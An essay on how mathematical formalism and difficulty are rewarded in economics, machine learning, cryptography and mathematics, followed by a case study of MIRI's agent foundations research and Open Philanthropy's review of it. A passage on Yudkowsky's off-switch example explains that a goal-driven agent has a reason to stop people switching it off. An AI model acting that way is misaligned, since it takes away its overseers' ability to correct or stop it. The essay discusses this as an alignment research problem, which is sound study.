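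In Eriksson's experiment with 200 people, participants tended to rate an abstract higher when it contained a meaningless equation. Eriksson did not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, but the groups for each subject were small, so a weak effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants also saw only an abstract. Most equations in published papers do mean something, so a reader who can't check one may reasonably take it as a sign of competence. A referee who has the whole paper and some training should be better at judging the equation.

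Biologists seem to react in the opposite way when they decide what to cite. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. Each additional equation per page of the main text was associated with 28 percent fewer citations. If the effect compounds, a paper with two more equations per page would get nearly 50 percent fewer citations. The difference came from non-theoretical papers, which cited equation-heavy papers less often. Equations in an appendix made no difference. In the University of Bristol's *Scientists struggle with mathematical details*, Fawcett suggested that moving some equations to an appendix might be the most pragmatic solution, though he preferred explaining them better.

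The study cannot separate the effect of equations from the effect of theory, because papers full of equations are mostly theoretical and might have had fewer readers even in plain prose. Chitnis and Smith (2012) replied in the same journal that readers should also make an effort to understand theory. That is fair, but a paper can't help its intended users if they don't read it.

The two studies are compatible because it is easier to admire a paper than to use it. A funder who does not know a field's mathematics is much like Eriksson's participants from the humanities, and may be too impressed by it. An engineer who would have to apply the results is more like the biologists, and may never open the paper. A formal theory can therefore keep its funding even as people stop using it.

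### Economics

Economists have long argued about these incentives. In a 1982 letter to *Science*, the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief reported that 54 percent of articles in the *American Economic Review* from 1977 to 1981 presented mathematical models without any data, up from 50 percent in the preceding five years. Only about 1 percent analysed data that the author had gathered. Leontief complained that the models led from arbitrary assumptions to "precisely stated but irrelevant theoretical conclusions".

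His count shows what the journal printed, which is weak evidence of what its referees preferred. If economists mostly submitted models without data, neutral referees would have produced the same figures.

In 1987 David Colander and Arjo Klamer published a survey of 212 graduate students at six leading American economics departments, in which they asked what puts a student on the fast track. Excellence in mathematics was rated very important by 57 percent of the students, and skill in empirical research by 16 percent. Only 3 percent thought a thorough knowledge of the economy was very important, and 68 percent called it unimportant. The students may have misjudged their profession, but people respond to the rewards they believe in, so these answers help explain what the students went on to write.

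Paul Romer introduced the term "mathiness" in a 2015 paper on the theory of economic growth. It means mathematics that impresses readers or shields an argument from scrutiny without supporting the paper's claims. Romer contrasted it with Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, in which the word "capital" corresponds to a variable in the equations, to figures in the national accounts, and to physical machines. In mathiness, the symbols are tied to words and measurements so loosely that an author can slip from one meaning to another.

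One of Romer's examples is a model by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll, in which an economy grows because people copy better ideas from one another. Their basic version assumes that somebody already has every productive idea anyone will ever use. They defended it as observationally equivalent to an economy where new ideas arrive at a very low rate β. Romer objected that the answer depends on the order in which one takes two limits. The chance that no new idea arrives in T years is e^(−βT). If β is one in ten thousand per year, this chance is 99 percent over a century, so an observer would almost certainly see an economy running out of ideas to copy. The two economies look alike only over an infinite horizon, so the economy with no new ideas is a singular limit of economies with very few.

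Romer had a stake in the dispute. His own work had challenged the view that economists can explain growth with perfectly competitive markets, and he accused his opponents of using mathematics to defend that view as a position in academic politics. Readers can check his objection about the limits without accepting his claims about his opponents' motives.

Economics has since moved away from pure theory. Daniel Hamermesh, who classified the articles in three top journals about every ten years, found that purely theoretical papers fell from 58 percent in 1983 to 19 percent in 2011. When Colander repeated the student survey in the early 2000s, 30 percent of students thought mathematics was very important for success, and 30 percent thought empirical research was. The share who thought knowledge of the economy was very important had risen only to 9 percent.

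Criticism alone probably did not bring this about, because Leontief had been making similar complaints since at least 1970. Computers and large data sets became cheap, and economists developed better methods for inferring causes from data, which gave ambitious students another way to show their skill. Economists still seem to be rewarded for technical accomplishment, but now of a more useful kind.

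### Machine learning

In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt listed mathiness, crediting Romer, among four bad habits in their field. They criticized theorems that authors add to give empirical results more authority but that do not support the paper's main claims. One example came from the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network during training. The paper included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, roughly those with a single valley to descend into. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but engineers kept using Adam because it worked.

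Steinhardt also admitted that the discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" in one of his own earlier papers had little to do with its learning algorithm but might have given readers a sense of theoretical depth. This admission is good evidence that some authors add formalism to impress people. But Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples by hand, so they could not show how common the practice was or whether it benefited authors.

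Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) later tested whether formalism helps a paper get accepted. In *PaperScorer*, they fitted a statistical model that predicts a conference's decision from features a computer can count. They used submissions to ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and a set of preprints written in conference formats. They counted a preprint as accepted if it appeared in the conference's proceedings, and as rejected otherwise. Half the papers in each set were accepted. Each feature's weight in the model shows how much the odds of acceptance change when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The table converts some of these weights into the chance of acceptance for a paper that would otherwise have had an even chance.

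| One standard deviation more of | ICLR submissions | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Paper length | 61.5% | 61.8% |
| References to figures, per page | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| Mathematical notation, per 1,000 words | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| Words such as "theorem", "lemma" and "proof" | 50.7% | 51.5% |

Papers with more mathematics were slightly more likely to be accepted, and longer papers had a much larger advantage. The effect of notation was about three times as large among the preprints, but the rejections there are less certain because some of those papers were never submitted to the conference. Together, these features predicted only 61 to 63 percent of the decisions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

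Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, compared the number of equations in ICLR papers with reviewers' scores for contribution and technical novelty. The rank correlation with contribution was 0.054 in 8,586 papers, which corresponds to about 0.3 percent of the variation in ranks. There was no detectable correlation with technical novelty. Jung and colleagues suggest that mathematical formulation can signal contribution, but a correlation this small gives an author hardly any reason to add an equation.

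Even these small effects may partly reflect differences between topics. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found that ICLR papers with the same average score had quite different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among papers scoring about 5, the average acceptance rate was 52.6 percent in the five most successful topics and 6.6 percent in the five least successful. The typical gap between two topics was smaller, about 6 percentage points in 2026, but still larger than most of the effects of mathematics in the table. Bandits, a fairly mathematical topic about choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, had an acceptance rate of about a third in 2025 and 2026, compared with 30 percent for all topics from 2021 to 2026.

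None of these studies measured whether the mathematics was relevant. Counting theorems does not distinguish those that explain why a method works from those that are only decorative, so reviewers could be rewarding either kind and punishing the other. The closest evidence on relevance comes from position papers, which argue for a view about the field. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) rated 191 of them from 1 to 5 on how closely they were tied to something concrete, such as a benchmark or a proposed experiment. The ratings had almost no correlation with reviewers' scores (−0.03 at one conference and +0.07 at the other). Position papers contain few theorems, so this result is not evidence about difficulty, but it suggests that reviewers do not reliably reward a connection to something outside the paper.

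Reviewers often pass over the mathematics. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark that compares reviews by language models with human ones, found that 42.7 percent of the human reviews engaged substantively with equations or formal results. Not all the other reviewers were negligent, since some papers have no formal content. Still, an author who adds an unnecessary theorem runs little risk of being asked what it is for. GPT-5 engaged with the mathematics in 75.8 percent of its reviews, so automated reviewers may catch more broken proofs, but a correct theorem can still have no bearing on the paper's claims.

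### Provable security

Cryptographers have had a sharper dispute over formalism than economists or machine-learning researchers, because they can often calculate how much a theorem guarantees. Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began the dispute in 2004 with "Another Look at 'Provable Security'", arguing that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to cryptography.

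A proof of security usually shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard. A signature scheme by Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway illustrates both the method and the complaint. It uses the RSA numbers n, e and d. The signer converts the message into a number h with a public scrambling function, called a hash. The signer then divides h^d by n and publishes the remainder as the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and again taking the remainder after division by n, which gives back h.

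Suppose a forger exists, and we want to use it to solve the RSA problem: given a number y, find an x for which x^e leaves remainder y. We run the forger and answer its requests for hashes ourselves, which the proof allows because it treats the hash as a perfectly random function. For nearly every message, we choose a random number r and give the remainder of r^e as the hash. Then r is a valid signature on that message, so we can also supply any signatures the forger requests. For one message, picked at random, we give y as the hash. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is the x we wanted.

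If the forger asks for q hashes, the chance that it picks the planted message is 1 in q, so we must expect to run it about q times. A forger that works for T steps can ask for nearly T hashes, so our method of solving the RSA problem may take about T² steps. Suppose the best way to solve the RSA problem for a given key length takes 2^80 steps. The proof then excludes only forgers for which T² is less than 2^80, which means they take fewer than 2^40 steps. An ordinary computer can do that many steps, about a trillion, in minutes. To exclude forgers that take up to 2^80 steps, a designer would need a key long enough that the RSA problem takes 2^160 steps.

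Koblitz and Menezes complained that designers usually kept the key short and advertised the scheme as provably secure. The theorem was true, but it guaranteed almost nothing about keys of the length people used.

Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory of cryptography, replied in a 2006 essay, "On Post-Modern Cryptography". He wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim, and accused Koblitz and Menezes of basic philosophical mistakes. He had long argued that cryptographers need firm foundations because an adversary will not behave as the designer expects, so intuition and trial runs are a dangerous basis for confidence. If practitioners read too much into a theorem, that is a good reason to state its assumptions more carefully, but hardly a reason to stop proving theorems.

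Views on idealization did not split neatly along the lines of the dispute. Goldreich, with Ran Canetti and Shai Halevi, had constructed schemes that are secure if the hash function is perfectly random but insecure with every real one. Koblitz and Menezes thought these schemes were too contrived to matter and trusted the idealized hash more than Goldreich did.

The history of RSA encryption supports both sides of the debate over security proofs. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke a widely used way of formatting messages before encryption, for which nobody had a proof. The main alternative, Bellare and Rogaway's OAEP, had come with one in 1994. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that this proof had a gap, which experts had overlooked for about seven years. Other cryptographers soon repaired the argument for RSA, and the scheme survived. A published proof can therefore be wrong, as Koblitz and Menezes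 have stressed. But the scheme designed to meet a precise definition of security did much better than the one designed by intuition, so the definition may have been more useful than the original proof.

This dispute was productive because the theorems were explicitly tied to the motivating problem. Because a proof came with numbers, critics could calculate what it guaranteed and show that the guarantee was too weak. Most theorems about idealized agents do not yet include anything an outsider could calculate in this way.

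### Conceptual contributions

Some theorists thought their own field overvalued difficulty. In 2008 a group of prominent theoretical computer scientists, including Goldreich and Christos Papadimitriou, signed a statement complaining that the committees that select conference papers gave too little weight to conceptual contributions, such as a new model, a new definition, or a new way of seeing a known subject.

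Good definitions are neglected partly because difficulty is easier to recognize than the value of a definition. A referee who struggles through a forty-page proof knows that it was hard, but a good definition often looks obvious once someone has written it down. The definition of security against an attacker who can have messages of his choice decrypted takes a few lines, and a committee judging by effort would have ranked it far below many forgotten proofs.

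Difficulty has the advantage, as a criterion, of being hard to fake. Anybody can introduce a new model and call it a conceptual advance, so a committee that rewards concepts must rely on its taste. Papadimitriou had listed the empty claims of applicability that theorists make, and empty claims of conceptual novelty are no harder to write. But rewarding a shallow new concept does less harm in one respect than rewarding difficulty for its own sake, because other people can see more quickly that the concept leads nowhere.

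Theorists also founded a conference for such work. It first met at Tsinghua University in Beijing in January 2010 as Innovations in Computer Science, and two years later became Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS). In the call for papers, the organizers ask for research with a strong conceptual message. This is a sensible way to change an incentive because it changes what referees judge rather than relying on their virtue. Nobody seems to have measured whether ITCS papers have mattered more than others. A concept can also be new and fruitful within theoretical computer science without any connection to an outside problem, so a conference like this protects better against baroque elaboration than against drift away from motivating problems.

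### When proofs are cheap

AI systems have begun to solve some difficult problems with little effort. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems. The computation needed to find them would have cost a customer about $200 per problem, though people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. In a much larger effort, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. In October it published the results it judged significant, as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related papers. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. By contrast, OpenAI spent millions of dollars of computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions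 that each carry a million-dollar prize.

Hard theorems have worked as a signal of good ideas partly because they were difficult to produce. Suppose half the papers in a field contain good ideas, and that 40 percent of these and 10 percent of the others contain a hard theorem. A paper with a hard theorem then has an 80 percent chance of containing good ideas. If anyone can buy such a theorem for $200, and 90 percent of both kinds of paper include one, that chance falls to 50 percent, the same as for any paper in the field. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever good and bad authors can buy hard theorems equally easily. Readers will probably take some time to adjust, and until they do, adding an impressive theorem will be more worthwhile for authors than ever.

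The October release also showed that many problems remain. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Only about 300 of the results had formal versions that a computer could check, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit called the release a "slopocalypse". He thought the word would apply even if every proof were right, because many experts would still have to spend months checking them, according to L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés*.

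Checking by computer would remove much of that burden, but it would not make the proofs readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". His complaint shows that he had always wanted more from a solution than correctness, including an explanation he could use on other problems.

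Other mathematicians disagree about how much their subject depended on proofs being scarce. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University on one of the results, about the Riemann zeta function: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". The medal rewards what a person has shown they can do, and the same theorem earns no such credit when a company produces hundreds at once. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that the release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. They had planned their careers around the credit they would get for solving difficult problems.

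Daniel Litt told *The Washington Post*, in a report carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026), that there was a chance high-quality mathematical research would disappear and human expertise in the subject would be lost altogether. If that happened, nobody would be left to judge whether a theorem was interesting, and a field could degenerate without anyone noticing.

Terence Tao is more hopeful. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he warns that a scarcity of proofs could give way to an overload, but expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter, how to present them, and what research should aim at. These are largely the skills that committees undervalued, according to the 2008 statement. If Tao is right, easily produced proofs could shift rewards in mathematics toward more useful work, as readily available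 data helped to do in economics.

There are already signs of a less welcome adjustment, in which the fame of a problem replaces the difficulty of its proof. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have used solutions to long-standing problems to market their models. More than two dozen Fields medallists protested in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened to undermine the purpose of mathematics. Famous problems are useful for marketing because outsiders don't need to understand a solution to appreciate that people failed to find one for decades. The companies are appealing to much the same weakness that Eriksson found in his readers. Outsiders also still find it hard to judge novelty. Scientific American reported that, in experts' opinion, two of the most exciting of the ten August results had used existing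 ideas without proper citation.

Formal alignment research is more exposed to this than most mathematics because many of its funders cannot judge the proofs. The academics who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 could at least assume that a theorem had taken its author months of thought, and that someone who had thought for months probably understood the subject. A funder in late 2026 can no longer assume either. Someone with a modest budget could define an idealized agent, have a model prove fifty theorems about it, and attach a computer-checked certificate to each one. The certificates would not show whether the agent resembles any system that people are likely to build, so the funder would have to ask how it relates to such systems.

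## The agent foundations programme at MIRI

In 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project tried to assess how MIRI's formal work related to the AI systems that people were likely to build. The funder published its conclusions, MIRI published a reply, and people on both sides have since revised their views. MIRI's work on agent foundations is therefore the best-documented case of formal alignment research, although the programme was small. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spent several years mainly explaining the dangers of advanced AI, and made technical research its main work only in 2013. In late 2016 it had seven technical researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million.

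### Problems left over when the rest is easy

MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Nate Soares, its executive director, had in mind cases such as an AI system with a very simple goal and vast computing power. If nobody can say how to make even that system safe, people are missing an idea that better engineering will not supply.

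Chess shows how a solution that assumes unlimited computing power can lead to a practical one. In 1950 Claude Shannon pointed out a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game. No real computer could do that, but later programs searched some moves ahead and estimated the outcome from there. In 1997 one of them beat the world champion. Soares thought alignment researchers did not yet have an equivalent of the unlimited chess program.

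*MIRI's Approach* (2015) describes MIRI's method, reducing a hard problem to a simpler one, as common in mathematics and computer science. A reader objected that MIRI was making the problem unnecessarily difficult, because developers could test safety early on a population of a hundred childlike AIs and keep propagating the safest designs as the systems became more intelligent. This would work if the dangerous faults showed up while the systems were still weak, which MIRI doubted.

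MIRI's agenda had three parts: designing agents that reliably pursue a goal, making agents tolerate human error, and specifying the right goals. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the first part the most attention because it raised "the largest number of currently tractable research questions". Researchers often choose problems for their tractability, but the number of tractable questions in an area does not show how much answering them would reduce the danger from AI.

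MIRI also compared its work to rocketry. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* distinguishes "rocket alignment", the technical work needed to reach the right destination, from launching a rocket safely and choosing a landing site. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the comparison in a 2018 dialogue set in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. A researcher there is working out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. She does not plan to launch spacecraft from a cannon, as a sceptic suspects, but she thinks that anyone confused about the cannonball cannot hope to steer a rocket to the Moon. Yudkowsky's point was that demanding a direct link from each result to a finished rocket would have ruled out the work that rocketry most needed.

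The cannonball is a good idealization because one can calculate how air resistance and mountains change its path and correct for them. MIRI's critics disputed whether an ideal reasoner is a good idealization of a real AI system in the same way, so the analogy explains MIRI's position but does not support it.

### The argument from basic science

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried to state MIRI's case in a form that he could assess. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours on detailed versions, which they found neither persuasive nor faithful to MIRI's views. In 2017 he settled for a simpler argument:

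1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough.
2. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor design mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Developers therefore need such an account first.

Dewey called this a "basic science" case because it depends on the general value of understanding, not on a claim that a particular theorem would prevent a particular accident. He thought basic science had an outstanding record, and mentioned Maxwell, Einstein and Turing but no failures.

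Soares accepted most of this summary but softened the third step. He thought that many small mistakes early in a design could make the resulting system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Programs that overrun the end of a text have caused security holes ever since. He thought most serious flaws would either stop the system from working or make it so obviously misaligned that its developers would not deploy it, rather than cause a catastrophe.

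Dewey then asked which failures the research would address. Soares answered that there was usually no simple match between an open problem and a failure. He said that a basic understanding of how an agent should reason about actions it does not take, for instance, would help people understand the first advanced systems in general, and so help with deception, unstable goals and several other problems. This connects the research to its motivating problem only indirectly, through the claim that understanding helps, and an outsider can hardly say what evidence would count against that connection.

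### What the reviewers concluded

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months. At the funder's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because a larger grant would be used to hire more people like them. One result concerned self-trust in theorem-proving software, and the other four dealt with logical uncertainty. One of those four was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and asked the funder to keep confidential.

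Four technical advisers took part in Open Philanthropy's review: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Each of the first four papers went to two of them. Eight outside academics also wrote reviews, but Open Philanthropy asked them only about the quality of the work. Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction after MIRI presented it to them in person. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours on the agenda's relevance to safety, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

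The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy took this as a reason to doubt its own verdict.

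The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but, except for the paper on theorem-proving software, unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and said a supervised student would have done substantially more.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who donated to MIRI that year, called this comparison bemusingly unfair. He said he would be ecstatic if a bright student who was told to work on AI safety and then left alone for three years produced results like MIRI's. He thought MIRI's main contribution was to put vague problems into technical form, after which the solutions were sometimes easy. He also pointed out that supervision speeds up work in an established field much more than it helps someone lay the foundations of a new one.

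Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had cared about theory-building too. One, for example, had asked why the conditions in MIRI's definition of a coherent reasoner were the right ones to study. Cotton-Barratt accepted this and concluded that he and the funder differed about how to read unclear writing. He thought there was probably something valuable behind it, while the funder suspected that if MIRI could not express the value clearly, there might not be much. Neither could settle this from the papers, and the comparison with a student did not help because it measured effort and skill.

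### Soares's predictions and Yudkowsky's method

Soares had given Open Philanthropy his forecasts of the reviews before it commissioned them. The table shows how likely he thought each verdict from the external reviewers was, and what they said.

| Paper | Bad | Indifferent | Good | What the external reviewers said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | one unexcited by the problem, one not very impressed |
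| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 35% | 57% | 8% | one found gaps in the proofs, one thought it added very little |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | technically impressive |

He was broadly right except about the paper on theorem-proving software, which had a single external reviewer. He had also expected no serious technical flaws. When a reviewer objected to the proof of the main theorem in "Asymptotic Convergence", he conceded that it was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

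MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against the research, but the work also lost one of its few outside checks. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to.

He later said the choice of papers involved an honest miscommunication. He had sent what MIRI considered its most important results of 2015, and "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" mattered to him mainly as a pair. The first describes a reasoner that respects logical relations, so that claims known to exclude one another never have probabilities adding up to more than 1. The second describes one that learns from patterns, such as the frequency of digits in π. The simplest ways of achieving these two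 properties were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. Each result was easy by itself, and MIRI finished one of the proofs in less than a week.

Soares had meant his low forecasts as a warning that the papers were weak evidence of MIRI's ability, but Open Philanthropy's staff thought he was dismissing only the external reviews. He said that if he had wanted to impress reviewers, he might have chosen a paper on cooperation between programs with limited resources and one on how ideal agents can learn to predict each other. MIRI had offered the second paper, but Open Philanthropy did not review it because it didn't meet other criteria. This account is plausible, but people who ask others to judge their research should expect to be judged on the papers they send.

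His written reply also said where he thought he and the advisers really disagreed. He thought that alignment needs a principled understanding of an AI's reasoning, and also that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. MIRI therefore did not need its theories to describe the machine learning of 2016. It hoped they would inspire people to build something easier to understand.

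In comments written before the reviews and appended to Soares's reply, Yudkowsky explained why neither man worried about looking unimpressive. He thought progress in AI safety consisted mainly of conceptual clarity. His example was an AI's off switch. An agent with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it would achieve less if they did. Stuart Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", which adjusts the agent's payoff so that it expects to do equally well whether or not somebody presses the switch. If it expects a payoff of 10 from continuing and 2 from stopping, the adjustment adds 8 to its payoff for stopping. The proposal failed as it stood, partly because an agent with no stake in the switch has no reason to keep it working. But Yudkowsky thought anyone who knew the idea would at least know there was an open problem.

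Yudkowsky expected solutions that people could use in a real AI to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, which reviewers would think they could have thought of themselves. He took a hard-looking proof in a MIRI result as a sign that the researchers were "flailing around" in a subject they did not yet understand. He had good reason to reject the kind of difficulty that impresses academic committees. However, his standard made MIRI harder to judge, because an outsider could not count either difficult theorems or apparently obvious ones against it. The fair test was whether anyone ended up using the simple ideas.

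### Two grants

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of the reviews. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, and acknowledged that it could have made a case for any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million.

Most of the funder's reasons for giving MIRI money did not depend on the theorems. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when few others did, and the advisers thought it deserved some reward for this. It had helped other useful researchers and organizations get started, and its pessimism added variety to a field with few full-time workers. Its staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. But the funder thought that MIRI had put off mainstream researchers with its undiplomatic style and had very little hands-on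 experience with machine learning. The funder said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

About a year later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement. A critic had bet $1,000, at even odds, that the next evaluation would be no more favourable. He lost, and the money went to MIRI.

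Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance. The review had persuaded the funder only that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". When an outside academic asked for the reasoning behind the grant, the staff said they did not have permission to share the reviewer's argument or identity. The decision made sense as a bet on an unusual approach, but the public record contains one anonymous opinion about the quality of a theorem, without any argument that the theorem would make AI safer.

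### How Dewey reached 10 percent

Dewey had studied the agenda longer than anyone else at Open Philanthropy, and he quantified his doubts about it. He considered only what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which he described as a search for axioms that would completely characterize good reasoning and decision-making.

He thought there was roughly a 25 percent chance that such axioms would apply to advanced AI systems. Much of that came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the systems of 2017. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone design an AI system, or predict or fix a problem in one. The closest precedent was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which no computer can run. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much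 less useful than what MIRI was promising. Engineers would also have to approximate the axioms, and the approximation might lose their good properties. It might be possible to describe a neural network as an approximation to ideal prediction and still learn nothing about how it might fail.

Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that the field was already using. He thought MIRI's work had better models in Shannon's theory of information, Turing's theory of computation and Bayesian probability, which people still use to design and analyse systems.

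Dewey also thought that a very promising approach would have won more strong supporters among AI researchers. He gave most weight to the views of his technical advisers, whom he considered strong researchers who understood the alignment problem. He took seriously the idea that MIRI's isolation and odd style might explain the lack of interest, since most philosophers had ignored its work on decision theory, which he considered a major advance in philosophy. But AI researchers had taken up other MIRI topics, such as the specification of values, which suggested that they were willing to listen. After taking the lack of support into account, he lowered his estimate to about 20 percent.

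This figure assumed that researchers did relatively little other alignment work. Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse, and it could ask for help when it was unsure. Christiano had argued that the system did not need a perfect grasp of human preferences, because even a rough one would be enough for it to consult its users and not manipulate them, which would lead to improvement. If this approach worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add, so Dewey lowered his estimate to about 10 percent.

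These figures are judgements, and Dewey expected parts of his analysis to be wrong. They also assume that the theory is already highly mature. If the chance of that were one in five, for example, the overall chance of significant help would be 2 percent. Even that could justify some spending if the stakes were high enough and few others were willing to pay. Partly for this reason, Dewey was excited to support some of the work, but he thought that MIRI was already about the right size. He said that an early result of this kind that applied to existing AI systems would raise his estimate most.

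### MIRI's changes of course

In 2015 Soares proposed his own benchmark, which was for MIRI to have a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. This would be an ideal agent like Hutter's AIXI, except that it would be part of the world it reasons about. He called this very ambitious, and in 2016 he thought logical induction looked like a promising step towards it. MIRI did not reach the benchmark.

MIRI had already begun to divide its efforts. It announced a second agenda, on machine learning, in May 2016 and turned to software experiments in 2017. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most results of this research private by default, partly because they might help people build more powerful AI. He described the aim as deconfusion. From then on, outsiders could not assess most of MIRI's work.

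In late 2020 MIRI's leaders concluded that the newer research was progressing too slowly to offer significant hope. A staff member later wrote that MIRI no longer had an organizational plan for solving alignment and was willing to fund any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope". Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and a few colleagues continued to work on agent foundations, as one interest among several.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left the organization later that year. Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past research had failed, but this had not convinced them that another kind of alignment research would do better.

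### Ngo's defence

Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2026 retrospective that the field had been wrong to leave this path. He wants alignment researchers to aim for new concepts that replace confused ones, as Newton's and Darwin's did, and he thinks agent foundations is the only part of the field that consistently does so. Some scientific theories apply far beyond the cases that suggested them. He argues that people who plan to affect something as unprecedented as superintelligence need theories like that, whereas the effects of improving current systems piece by piece are mostly unpredictable. Ngo now works on agent foundations himself and acknowledges the conflict of interest. But he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, so he didn't adopt the view to justify a career he already had.

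Much of Ngo's criticism concerns money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, several university groups almost $10 million in total, and OpenAI $30 million. MIRI had been right about the importance of AI risk long before prestigious people were, and Ngo thinks any funder willing to gamble on rare successes should have overfunded it. He accuses Dewey of relying on the research taste of people who did not yet take advanced AI seriously.

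That describes some of the external professors better than it describes the advisers. Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two colleagues. Dewey called their assessment probably the most important single piece of evidence for his view that AI researchers saw little promise in the work. Being right early about a danger is also only moderate evidence that someone has the right method for preventing it.

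Several readers objected to Ngo's scientific argument. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that before Newton, Darwin and Turing, people would have said the same about motion, life and mathematical thought, though he agreed that some fields have remained messy. Another reader said that only a few people had seriously tried to find simple laws of intelligence, whereas enormous effort has gone into deep learning.

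Others asked what discovery in agent foundations would help with alignment without also helping people build more capable systems. Ngo admitted that this was a deep gap in his argument. The gap matters a great deal because he blames the rest of the field mainly for accelerating AI.

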